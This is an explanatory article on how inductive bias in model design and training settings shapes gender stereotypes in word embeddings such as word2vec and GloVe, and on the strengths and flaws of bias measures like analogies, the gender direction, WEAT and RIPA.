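# Inductive biases in model design and the spread of gender stereotypes from word embeddings into applications

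## What inductive bias is and how words become vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. A program learns these vectors from large amounts of unlabelled text. Other programs, such as translation systems, search engines and résumé rankers, then take the vectors as input. The vectors encode gender associations as well as the meanings of words. Some of these associations are gender stereotypes, which link a gender to a word whose meaning doesn't specify one. For example, in a well-known embedding trained on Google News articles, "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

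Some of these associations come straight from the text, while others come partly from the training algorithm, architecture and settings that the system's builders chose. People who build or evaluate such a system need to tell these sources apart, because cleaner text will not fix a fault in the algorithm. The system's built-in assumptions are called its inductive bias, a confusing term because most people take "bias" to mean unfairness.

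### Two meanings of "bias"

In his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no prior preference among the rules that fit its data cannot generalise. Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule from three yes-or-no features. There are 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the program sees the right answers for 5 of the inputs, 8 rules still fit perfectly. For each of the 3 unseen inputs, four of those rules give "yes" and four give "no". More data would settle the answers for the inputs it covers, but the rules would stay tied on any input still unseen. To predict those answers, the program needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some rules over others that does not come from the data. It might favour simpler rules, for example, or rules that treat similar inputs alike.

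Designers build the preference in by limiting the kinds of function that the program may consider. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020), a survey of how researchers use the word "bias", describes the trade-off. The program fits the noise in its data if the choice of functions is too wide, and misses the pattern if it is too narrow. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) lists some common inductive biases, such as the assumption that neighbouring data points belong to the same group, or that a straight line separates one group from another. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single inductive bias is best for every task. Whether an assumption helps depends on whether it is true of the case at hand. The forum essay *Inductive Bias* describes a program that sees one white swan and predicts that every later swan will be white,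 which requires the extra assumption that all swans are the same colour.

In everyday use, "bias" is a moral term. In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), the philosopher Catherine Stinson adopts a definition from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, under which a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Stinson then asks how a neutral preference can lead to unfair discrimination. Her simplest example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Stinson also once supervised an exam where alphabetical order had put almost only Asian students in one hall,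 but this disadvantaged nobody because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

Stinson's example from machine learning is closer to embeddings. The k-means algorithm sorts data points into k clusters so that the points lie as near as possible, in total, to the centres of their clusters. If the data contain a large, spread-out group of people and a small group some distance away, and the algorithm has to find two clusters, the total is lowest when both centres sit inside the large group. The algorithm therefore treats the small group as outliers. Researchers whom Stinson cites changed the quantity that the algorithm minimises, and each group got its own cluster from the same data. This refutes the common claim that unfair results can only come from unfair data, and it is consistent with the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's argument that choices in model design express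 a preference about how the model will behave.

Designers can also use an inductive bias to make the result fairer. Hellström and colleagues point out that a designer may exclude every function whose error rate differs between two groups and let the program choose among the rest, which strengthens the inductive bias.

### Words as vectors

Embeddings rest on their own inductive bias, the assumption that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists formulated this idea, now called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green like spinach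 or chard.

A program can imitate this by counting. For each word it records how often every other word turns up within, say, four places to the left or right. The row of counts is the word's vector. Jurafsky and Martin give real counts from Wikipedia, of which these are a few:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
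| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With the three columns above, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, and "cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018. The cosine ignores length, so it doesn't matter that "information" has about twice the counts of "digital". A rough measure of a word's gender association is its cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he".

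The distributional hypothesis works very well, but it also explains why word vectors pick up stereotypes so easily. "Waitress" often appears near "she" because of what the word means, while "nurse" does so because women have mostly done the job and because of what people have written about them. The counts of neighbouring words look much the same in both cases, so a method that learns only from neighbouring words cannot directly distinguish meaning from stereotype.

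### How SGNS trains an embedding

Vectors of raw counts are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. The methods that made embeddings popular in the 2010s produce short, dense vectors, typically of a few hundred numbers each. The best known is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), part of the word2vec software. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013).

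Skip-gram learns vectors that are good at predicting a word's neighbours. Computing these predictions directly is very slow, because each one needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, which may contain millions of words. Negative sampling replaces the prediction with the easier task of deciding whether a pair of words came from the text or was made up by the program.

Before training, the program deletes the rarest words, which in the original experiments were those with fewer than five occurrences, and thins out the most frequent. It discards each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, usually about 0.00001. A word that makes up one thousandth of the text loses 90% of its occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues wanted to remove uninformative words like "the", but the formula depends only on frequency, so it also thins out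 other frequent words, including "he" and "she".

The program then slides a window along the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, uses the snippet "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch of". With a window of two words on each side, "apricot" forms true pairs with "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". The program draws the window size at random for each position, between one and the maximum, as *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes. Close neighbours therefore enter more pairs than distant ones.

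For every true pair, the program creates k false ones by pairing the same word with random words from the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues found that k between 5 and 20 works for small collections of text and that 2 to 5 is enough for large ones. Frequent words are drawn more often as false partners, but not in proportion to their frequency. The program raises each word's frequency to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. The researchers chose this distribution because it performed best of the several they tried.

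Last comes the update. Each word has two vectors, one for its role as the central word (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (c). The program turns the dot product of the two into a probability that the pair is genuine, using the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tries to make the following quantity as large as possible for each true pair, where c₁ to cₖ are the neighbour vectors of the random words:

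log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₖ)

In practice, training adjusts the vectors slightly after each pair. If η is the step size, a true pair adds η(1 − σ(w · c)) × c to the word's vector, which moves w towards c. A false pair subtracts ησ(w · cᵢ) × cᵢ, which moves w away from cᵢ. The neighbour vectors get matching corrections. If a full step is ηc, a true pair with σ(w · c) = 0.9 moves the word a tenth of a step, and one with σ(w · c) = 0.1 moves it nine tenths, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the current vectors get wrong. After millions or billions of these updates, users normally keep the w vectors and discard the c vectors.

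Although no step in this procedure refers to gender, each time "nurse" shares a window with "she", its vector moves a little towards the neighbour vector of "she". The vectors of "midwife" and "actress" move the same way when those words appear near "she", so all three vectors end up with a component in common.

### What the vectors approximate

For a while nobody could say quite what quantity this procedure was computing. The answer turned out to be an old one from computational linguistics, pointwise mutual information or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

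PMI(w, c) = log( n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c)) )

Here n(w, c) is the number of times the pair (w, c) occurs, n(w) is the number of pairs in which w is the target word, n(c) is the number in which c is the context word, and N is the total number of pairs.

In an invented example, a text yields 1,000,000 pairs. The central word is "nurse" in 1,000 of them, and the neighbour is "she" in 10,000 and "he" in 20,000. By chance alone, "nurse" would appear with "she" 10 times and with "he" 20 times. If it actually appears with "she" 40 times and with "he" 10 times, then PMI(nurse, she) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 and PMI(nurse, he) = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, using natural logarithms. The difference, about 2.08, is what the text contributes to the gender association of "nurse", at least for these two neighbours.

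In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed how SGNS relates to this. They collected all the terms of the training objective that involve one particular pair. With x standing for w · c, those terms are

n(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × (n(w) × n(c) / N) × log σ(−x)

The first part comes from the true pairs and pushes x up. The second comes from the false pairs and pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of x at which the two balance:

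w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Multiplying every word vector by every neighbour vector thus reproduces a table of PMI values, each lowered by the same constant. This is called matrix factorisation, and SGNS does it implicitly, without ever constructing the matrix. With k = 5, the constant is 1.61, and the targets for "nurse" become −0.22 with "she" and −2.30 with "he", but the gap between them is still 2.08. If the factorisation were perfect, the number of negative samples would not affect this gap, and SGNS would only reproduce the associations already in the text.

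It is not perfect, though, because the derivation assumes that every dot product can take any value, which in general needs vectors about as long as the vocabulary. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) states this assumption and mentions later work that relaxes it. Mikolov and colleagues used 300 dimensions for a vocabulary of 692,000 words. With so few dimensions, SGNS can't fit every value exactly, and its design determines where the errors fall. It weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones, so it gets the frequent pairs roughly right and fits the rare ones less closely. Singular value decomposition gives every cell of the table the same weight. Levy and Goldberg note that weighted and unweighted fitting have the same perfect solution but generalise differently when there are too few dimensions to reach it. I think much of the inductive bias of SGNS lies in how it distributes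 these errors.

Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia text, using one negative sample per pair. With 100 dimensions, SGNS ended up 31.4% away from the best possible value of its objective. With 1,000 dimensions, it was 7.4% away. The number of dimensions therefore changes how closely the vectors follow the co-occurrence counts, even when the text stays the same.

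The theorem also does not directly cover gender associations, because it concerns the product of a word vector and a neighbour vector, while a gender association compares two word vectors, such as those of "nurse" and "she". Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words a high dot product, although it clearly tends to. The PMI gap in the text is therefore a guide to the gender association in the embedding, but the association still has to be measured.

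The same paper also proposes a variant that uses the shifted PMI values directly as vectors and replaces every negative value with zero. With k = 1, the entries for "nurse" become 1.39 and 0, and the gap shrinks from 2.08 to 1.39. With k = 5, both entries are zero and the gap is gone. These small choices change the gap even though the text stays the same, but the stereotype may well survive in the thousands of other entries in the vector for "nurse". Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, found that such choices and settings also affect accuracy. They accounted for much of the advantage of the newer embeddings over older counting methods, and that advantage carried over when the older methods adopted them.

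GloVe, another popular method, fits its vectors, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. *Why So Down?* (2019) reports that these constants closely track word frequency and that GloVe therefore also seems to factorise a variant of PMI. fastText builds a word's vector partly from the strings of letters inside the word. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it.

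### From the text to a decision

A company might train a program to shortlist job applicants, using a ready-made embedding to process their résumés. Hellström and colleagues name most of the things that can go wrong between the original text and the shortlist.

The text itself has co-occurrence bias when a word appears disproportionately often with words for one group. One score for this bias is a simple share. In the invented example, "nurse" appeared with "she" 40 times and "he" 10 times, so its score for "she" is 40/50 = 0.8, and anything above 0.5 counts as a lean towards women. This score and PMI can give different results. An occupation that appeared with "she" 10 times and "he" 20 times would lean male by the share, but its PMI with both words would be zero, because "he" is twice as common in that text. Neither formula shows whether the greater number of men in the text is itself part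 of the problem.

Inductive bias and what the survey calls hyperparameter bias enter when someone trains the embedding. Hyperparameters are settings that the designer chooses rather than learns from the data, such as the vector length, the window size and the number of negative samples. Hellström and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of bias are hard to separate. The number of layers in a neural network, for example, is strictly part of the inductive bias, but practitioners treat it as a hyperparameter.

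When the company uses the embedding in its shortlisting program, the program inherits any associations in the vectors. This is inherited bias, and word embeddings are one of the survey's examples of it. Training the shortlisting program adds a second round of inductive and hyperparameter bias, which may weaken an inherited association, leave it unchanged or, as some experiments have found, strengthen it.

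Uncertainty bias arises when a company uses a program's answers to make decisions. Many programs attach a probability to each answer, and many companies act only on answers above some threshold. A program trained on few examples of women in engineering jobs may class a woman's résumé as suitable but with a lower probability than a man's. The company can then reject her because that probability is below the threshold, even if the embedding is not at fault.

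Model bias, finally, is bias in the finished program, which an auditor usually finds as a difference in some error rate between groups. There are many such rates, and a program often cannot equalise them all at once. Most of them also treat past decisions as the correct answers. If the company's recruiters used to turn down good female candidates, a program that copies their decisions faithfully will look free of model bias. The survey concludes that the earlier kinds of bias "may or may not" influence the model, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. A gender association in an embedding is therefore a reason to test the application, but by itself it does little to predict the result.

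What counts as harm also depends on the application. Researchers distinguish representational harm, where a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, from allocative harm, where a person loses a job, a loan or some other good. An image search for "CEO" that returns almost only men causes representational harm. Hellström and colleagues mention that Google's search did this when women ran about 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and that Google reportedly changed the algorithm to show more women. The original results were not far from the facts, but error rates can't settle whether a search engine should show the world as it is or as it should be, because that is a dispute about values. The shortlisting program can cause allocative harm, and the evidence for that has to come from which applicants it passed over and whether it selected equally qualified men.

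## Measuring the gender associations of names and occupations

Counting phrases is an unreliable way to measure gender associations, even in some of the clearest cases. "Male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse" in English text, presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mostly when the nurse is a man, so nursing would count as a male job by this measure. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and the reverse case, "female quarterback". Word vectors partly avoid the problem because they draw on all the words around "nurse", not only the one before it.

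That paper uses the Google News word2vec embedding, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers kept 26,377 common lower-case entries and scaled every vector to length 1.

### Analogies

The easiest first test is an analogy. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program takes the vector of "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result. With the Google News vectors, that word is "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to …" with "nurse".

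A few examples don't show how common such pairs are, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies automatically from "she" and "he" alone. They scored each pair of words x and y by cos(she − he, x − y), with a score of zero for any pair whose vectors were more than 60 degrees apart. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least five workers called the analogy stereotyped for 29 pairs, such as "sewing" with "carpentry" and "nurse" with "surgeon", and appropriate for 72 pairs, such as "queen" with "king".

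The famous analogy examples owe a good deal to a software rule that excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. In an invented vocabulary of four words, let the vectors be man (1, 0), woman (0, 1), engineer (0.8, 0.6) and nurse (0.6, 0.8). "Man is to engineer as woman is to …" gives engineer − man + woman = (−0.2, 1.6). This has a cosine of 0.99 with "woman", 0.72 with "nurse" and 0.50 with "engineer", so the nearest word is "woman", which is useless as an answer. Standard software therefore excludes "man", "engineer" and "woman". Only "nurse" is left, so it would be the answer whatever the direction of its vector.

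Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted the ban and repeated the best-known queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

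The ban on returning a word from the question makes sense for "king", where the right answer has to be a different word. For "doctor", the unbiased answer is "doctor", which the software cannot return. Without the ban, accuracy on a standard test set of ordinary analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21, often because the program answered that man is to king as woman is to king. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the ban in their appendix, but Nissim and colleagues believe few people who repeat the examples know about it.

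The pair-generating formula depends less on the choice of question, but its results still depend on its settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which gives "midwife" as a woman's counterpart to "doctor". Searching the whole vocabulary gives "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency. Slightly tightening the limit on the distance between the two words changes "midwife" to "nurse", and tightening it further gives "doctors".

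People also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a team that accidentally entered a query in reverse, found an offensive analogy anyway, and published it in the direction it had intended. A later version of the same paper reported an answer that ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Researchers who use analogies should fix the queries in advance, allow the input words as answers, and print the top ten answers. Nissim and colleagues don't doubt that embeddings contain stereotypes, but they object to using analogies as the evidence. Analogies also don't give auditors the quantity they need, because the output is a word.

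### The gender direction

Projection measures a word's gender association as the dot product of its vector with the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", scaled to length 1. In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" are homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those furthest towards "he" are maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher and captain. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to label each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the workers' judgements. They repeated the projection on GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, and the two sets of projections had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern isn't specific to one news archive or one algorithm.

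A single pair of words is a shaky basis, though. "Man" can also mean humankind, or be a verb, or an exclamation. The researchers therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed their first principal component, the line along which the ten differences vary most. This one line accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction, g. Their overall score for a set N of words that should be neutral is the average size of the projection:

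DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|

In the invented example, the gender direction g is (−0.71, 0.71). "Nurse" scores 0.14 and "engineer" scores −0.14, so DirectBias, the average of the absolute scores, is 0.14. For 327 occupations in word embeddings trained on Google News, DirectBias was 0.08.

It is hard to say whether 0.08 is a lot, because vectors pointing in random directions, with no gender in them, would average about 0.05 in 300 dimensions and about 0.11 in 50. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram at several vector lengths on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles, and the score fell steadily as the vectors got longer. In many cases vector length changed the score more than the choice of text did, and Twitter and Wikipedia swapped places in the ranking at some lengths. The cosine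 between any two arbitrary words also shrinks as vectors get longer, so the lower scores don't show that longer vectors contain fewer stereotypes.

The ranking of the professions was much more stable, at least from 128 dimensions upwards. Mirzaev and colleagues drew random samples from the word lists and recomputed the score each time. The difference between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was no larger than the variation between samples (p > 0.5), while the programming forum scored reliably higher than politics (p < 0.001). Comparing two embeddings therefore requires the same number of dimensions, otherwise identical settings, and a range from resampled word lists alongside each score.

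Gender can also link two words that both look neutral. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although neither sport has anything to do with reception desks. To measure this, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract each word's component along g, rescale what is left to length 1, and see how much of the original similarity disappears:

β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

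Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the two vectors without their gender components. β is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball". The second value should be near zero, because pitchers play softball.

### WEAT

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to find associations that people may not report. It times how quickly they sort words into paired categories. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, replaced reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

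s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. (*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) prints a maximum in place of each sum, which would let the most extreme word in each set decide the result.) For the p-value, the program divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the statistic comes out larger than the real one. The effect size puts the result on a common scale:

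effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In the invented example, X is "engineer", Y is "nurse", A is "man" and B is "woman". "Engineer" scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and "nurse" scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the effect size is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, the largest possible value.

When each target set contains only one word, any two words with different scores give an effect size of 2 or −2, so a value of 2 doesn't show a strong association. If the scores are p and q, each lies |p − q|/2 from their average, which makes the standard deviation |p − q|/2 and the effect size 2 or −2. Even scores of 0.001 and 0 give 2. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation always gives 1.41 or −1.41.) The p-value is also uninformative, because two words can be divided in only two ways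 and the result is always 0 or 0.5. With eight words in each target set, there are 12,870 possible divisions, and the effect size and p-value start to be informative.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, mostly using sets of eight words taken from earlier psychology experiments. Male first names such as John and Paul lay closer to career words, and female names such as Amy and Joan closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 (p < 0.001). Arts words leaned female when compared with mathematics words (1.06) or science words (1.24), which leaned male. Human subjects had shown the same associations, with an effect size of 0.72 for career and family. The human and WEAT effect sizes aren't comparable, because the first depends on the spread among thousands of people and the second on the spread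 among sixteen words.

A variant of the test takes one set of words at a time, divides each word's score by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the gender words, and compares the result with a real-world statistic. For 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jordan, they correlated at 0.84 with the share of women in the 1990 census. To make the lists, the researchers shortened job titles to one word, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer", and dropped titles they couldn't shorten. They also dropped the 20% of names that looked least like names, to exclude words like "Will".

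### Frequency, word lists and RIPA

WEAT has a less visible weakness because it compares words by cosine. A cosine divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, and a vector's length depends partly on how often the word occurs. Suppose a word has a dot product of 0.6 with both a male and a female word, so that the text links it equally to the two. If its vector has length 1 and the male and female vectors have lengths 1 and 1.2, the cosines are 0.6 and 0.5, and the WEAT score leans male. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that under idealised conditions a neutral word gets a neutral score only if the two gender words are equally frequent.

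They add that this often matters little, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most collections of text. That assumption is less safe for pronouns. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, counted over 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 4.8 million of "she". Counting the attribute words before running the test takes a few minutes and would reveal such an imbalance.

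The choice of attribute words can also reverse the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that "door" was the more male of the two when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both times the effect size was 2 and the p-value was 0. When they compared "dog" with "cat" using "womanly" and "manly", a difference of 0.001 was enough to produce the maximum effect size. The arithmetic guarantees these extreme values when each set contains a single word, and larger sets would avoid them. But the change of direction comes from the vectors, and a larger set could still lean one way because of who compiled it. The best safeguard against this is to run the test with several published lists and report every result, including the ones that disagree.

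Their own replacement for WEAT is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of gender words x and y it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, the first principal component of the differences replaces the fraction. In the invented example, RIPA is 0.14 for "engineer" and −0.14 for "nurse". These values match the projections except for the sign, because all four vectors have length 1. On raw vectors the two measures differ because RIPA does not divide by the length of w or by the separate lengths of x and y. A word whose dot product with each gender word is 0.6 therefore has a RIPA of zero.

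It also has a meaning in terms of the text. If SGNS fitted its co-occurrence table perfectly, RIPA would be proportional to

log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

which compares how likely w is in the company of x and in the company of y. In the invented text from the account of PMI, "nurse" made up 40 of the 10,000 pairs with "she" and 10 of the 20,000 pairs with "he". The ratio is 8 and its logarithm is 2.08, the same as the PMI gap. An auditor who has the original text can therefore work out what RIPA should be and compare it with what the vectors give.

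Ethayarajh and colleagues say the choice of gender pair hardly affects RIPA, so "king" and "queen" would work as well as "man" and "woman". That holds if the vector differences within each pair are nearly parallel across pairs, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in practice they are not. RIPA also needs the original vectors, because scaling them to length 1, as many people do when loading them, removes the information that distinguishes RIPA from cosine similarity.

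This measure also deliberately lacks a significance test. Whether an association might be a fluke depends on how often the words appeared together in the text, which the vectors do not record. "Nurse" with 40 occurrences near "she" is better evidence than a rare job title with two, even if the vectors look equally gendered. WEAT's p-value does not account for this, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call its notion of significance "disingenuous". Where the original counts are available, they can be used to check the association.

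Researchers still use WEAT and are still trying to fix its flaws. Word vectors tend to bunch together in a few directions, which distorts the cosines between them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes first "whitening" the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they spread evenly.

### How far the scores agree

A measurement should give roughly the same result when repeated. To test this, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained SGNS and GloVe embeddings on three collections of text, making 32 copies of each embedding that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting vectors and other chance elements of training. They scored thousands of words against 23 gender pairs using the difference of cosines, RIPA and a neighbour count. The neighbour count is the share of a word's 100 nearest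 neighbours that lean male minus the share that lean female.

Measured gender associations were fairly consistent across random seeds. Most words and gender pairs had a reliability above 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. Rare words were less reliable. In SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia, about 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than their plurals.

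The scoring rules, however, had low consistency with one another for most words and most gender pairs. The choice between SGNS and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in that consistency. The same paper also reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between the rules across words, which seems to conflict with the low consistency. The rules probably agree fairly well about which gender a word is associated with, but much less about how strongly, or about the effect of changing the gender pair. If so, a list of the most gendered occupations is more reliable than the score of any one occupation.

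Words meant to represent one concept also sometimes gave inconsistent scores. Caliskan's eight mathematics words gave consistent scores in vectors from a Reddit science forum but not in vectors from a history forum, where people presumably use "addition" and "numbers" in other ways. Du and colleagues conclude that researchers should be more critical about applying such measures. For a practitioner, this means training a few copies of the embeddings with different seeds, especially if the words are rare, and using at least two scoring rules. A finding that appears under only one rule is weak. A score that passes these checks is repeatable but may still not be valid.

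### Accurate knowledge or stereotype

The gender associations of occupation words have a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of jobs in those occupations, so the embedding may just have learned facts about employment, such as that most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues describe some of their own results as "simply veridical" and reserve the word "prejudice" for others.

Historical data give some support to this view. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained mostly on American books and magazines. They averaged the vectors of the male words and of the female words, and scored each occupation by how much further it lay from one average than from the other. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the scores tracked the share of women in each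 occupation in census data. The relationship barely changed over time, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female in any decade. As women entered more occupations after the 1950s, the average association of occupations with men weakened.

The gender associations of adjectives also changed. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990. Adjective scores can't be checked against census figures, but they correlated with ratings that psychologists collected from volunteers in 1977 and 1990. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on single words, and they acknowledge that the books of 1910 may not reflect what most people thought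 at the time.

But the same paper also has the best evidence that the associations reflect stereotypes and not just employment. In the Google News vectors, the gender makeup of each occupation's workforce explained 46% of the variation in the occupations' gender associations, well short of the 81% implied by Caliskan's correlation of 0.90. The two papers used different embeddings, job lists and formulas, so that correlation can't be assumed to hold in general. Garg and colleagues then added the crowd workers' stereotype ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues. For the occupations with both kinds of data, ratings alone explained 66% of the variation and workforce makeup alone explained 41%. When both were in one regression, the ratings remained strongly significant (p < 0.00001), but workforce makeup was not significant (p > 0.2). Where people thought a job was more female than its workforce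 was, the embedding tended to overstate the job's association with women too.

The vectors follow what people believe about jobs more closely than who does them, which is evidence against the claim that they only reflect employment statistics. The regression can't show that who does the jobs has no effect, because people form their beliefs partly by seeing who does the work, and correlated causes are hard to separate by regression. The job shares are also from 2015, which doesn't match the period of the news articles, and crowd workers don't represent the whole population.

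Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a link between "computer programmer" and "he" might be a useful statistic in some applications. They still recommend neutrality, because a system that acts on such links may widen the gender gap. Their example is a search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory offered 127 nearly identical student pages. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, an embedding that places computing words closer to male names would help to rank John's page first. Even if the association is accurate for the profession, it gives no useful information about John or Mary, who are both already PhD students in computer science.

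*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a man and a woman have each performed surgery. The prompts ask a language model which of them is more likely to be a doctor, and separately how accurate and how fair it is for someone to say that the woman is less likely to be one. An audit should also rate accuracy and fairness separately. A statistic that helps with a guess about strangers can be useless or unfair once there is direct evidence about the person, such as a résumé.

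Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, draws a different practical conclusion than Bolukbasi does. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, he argues against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the associations. He would treat them as part of the language and have designers decide explicitly which ones a system may act on. Both positions are compatible with the measurements, but they differ over where to intervene. Under the definition used here, the association of "nurse" with women is a gender stereotype regardless of whether it is accurate or harmful.

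### What two-gender word lists leave out

Every measure so far subtracts a female quantity from a male one, or the reverse. A word that has little to do with either set scores about zero, and so does a word that is close to both. Dev and colleagues show how much this hides, with cosines from GloVe vectors:

| | man | woman | man minus woman | transman | transwoman | nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
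| doctor | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.018 | −0.062 | −0.088 | 0.037 |
| engineer | 0.551 | 0.409 | 0.142 | −0.152 | −0.271 | −0.243 |
| nurse | 0.616 | 0.746 | −0.130 | −0.095 | 0.050 | 0.129 |
| stylist | 0.382 | 0.455 | −0.073 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.015 |

By the usual measure, "doctor" is almost perfectly neutral, with a difference of 0.018. The gap between "man" or "woman" and the last three words is more than forty times as large, but a score based on "man" and "woman" cannot measure it. Treating non-binary people as the midpoint of the gender direction would not help either, because their problem in these vectors is mostly the lack of a link to any occupation, rather than a link to the wrong ones.

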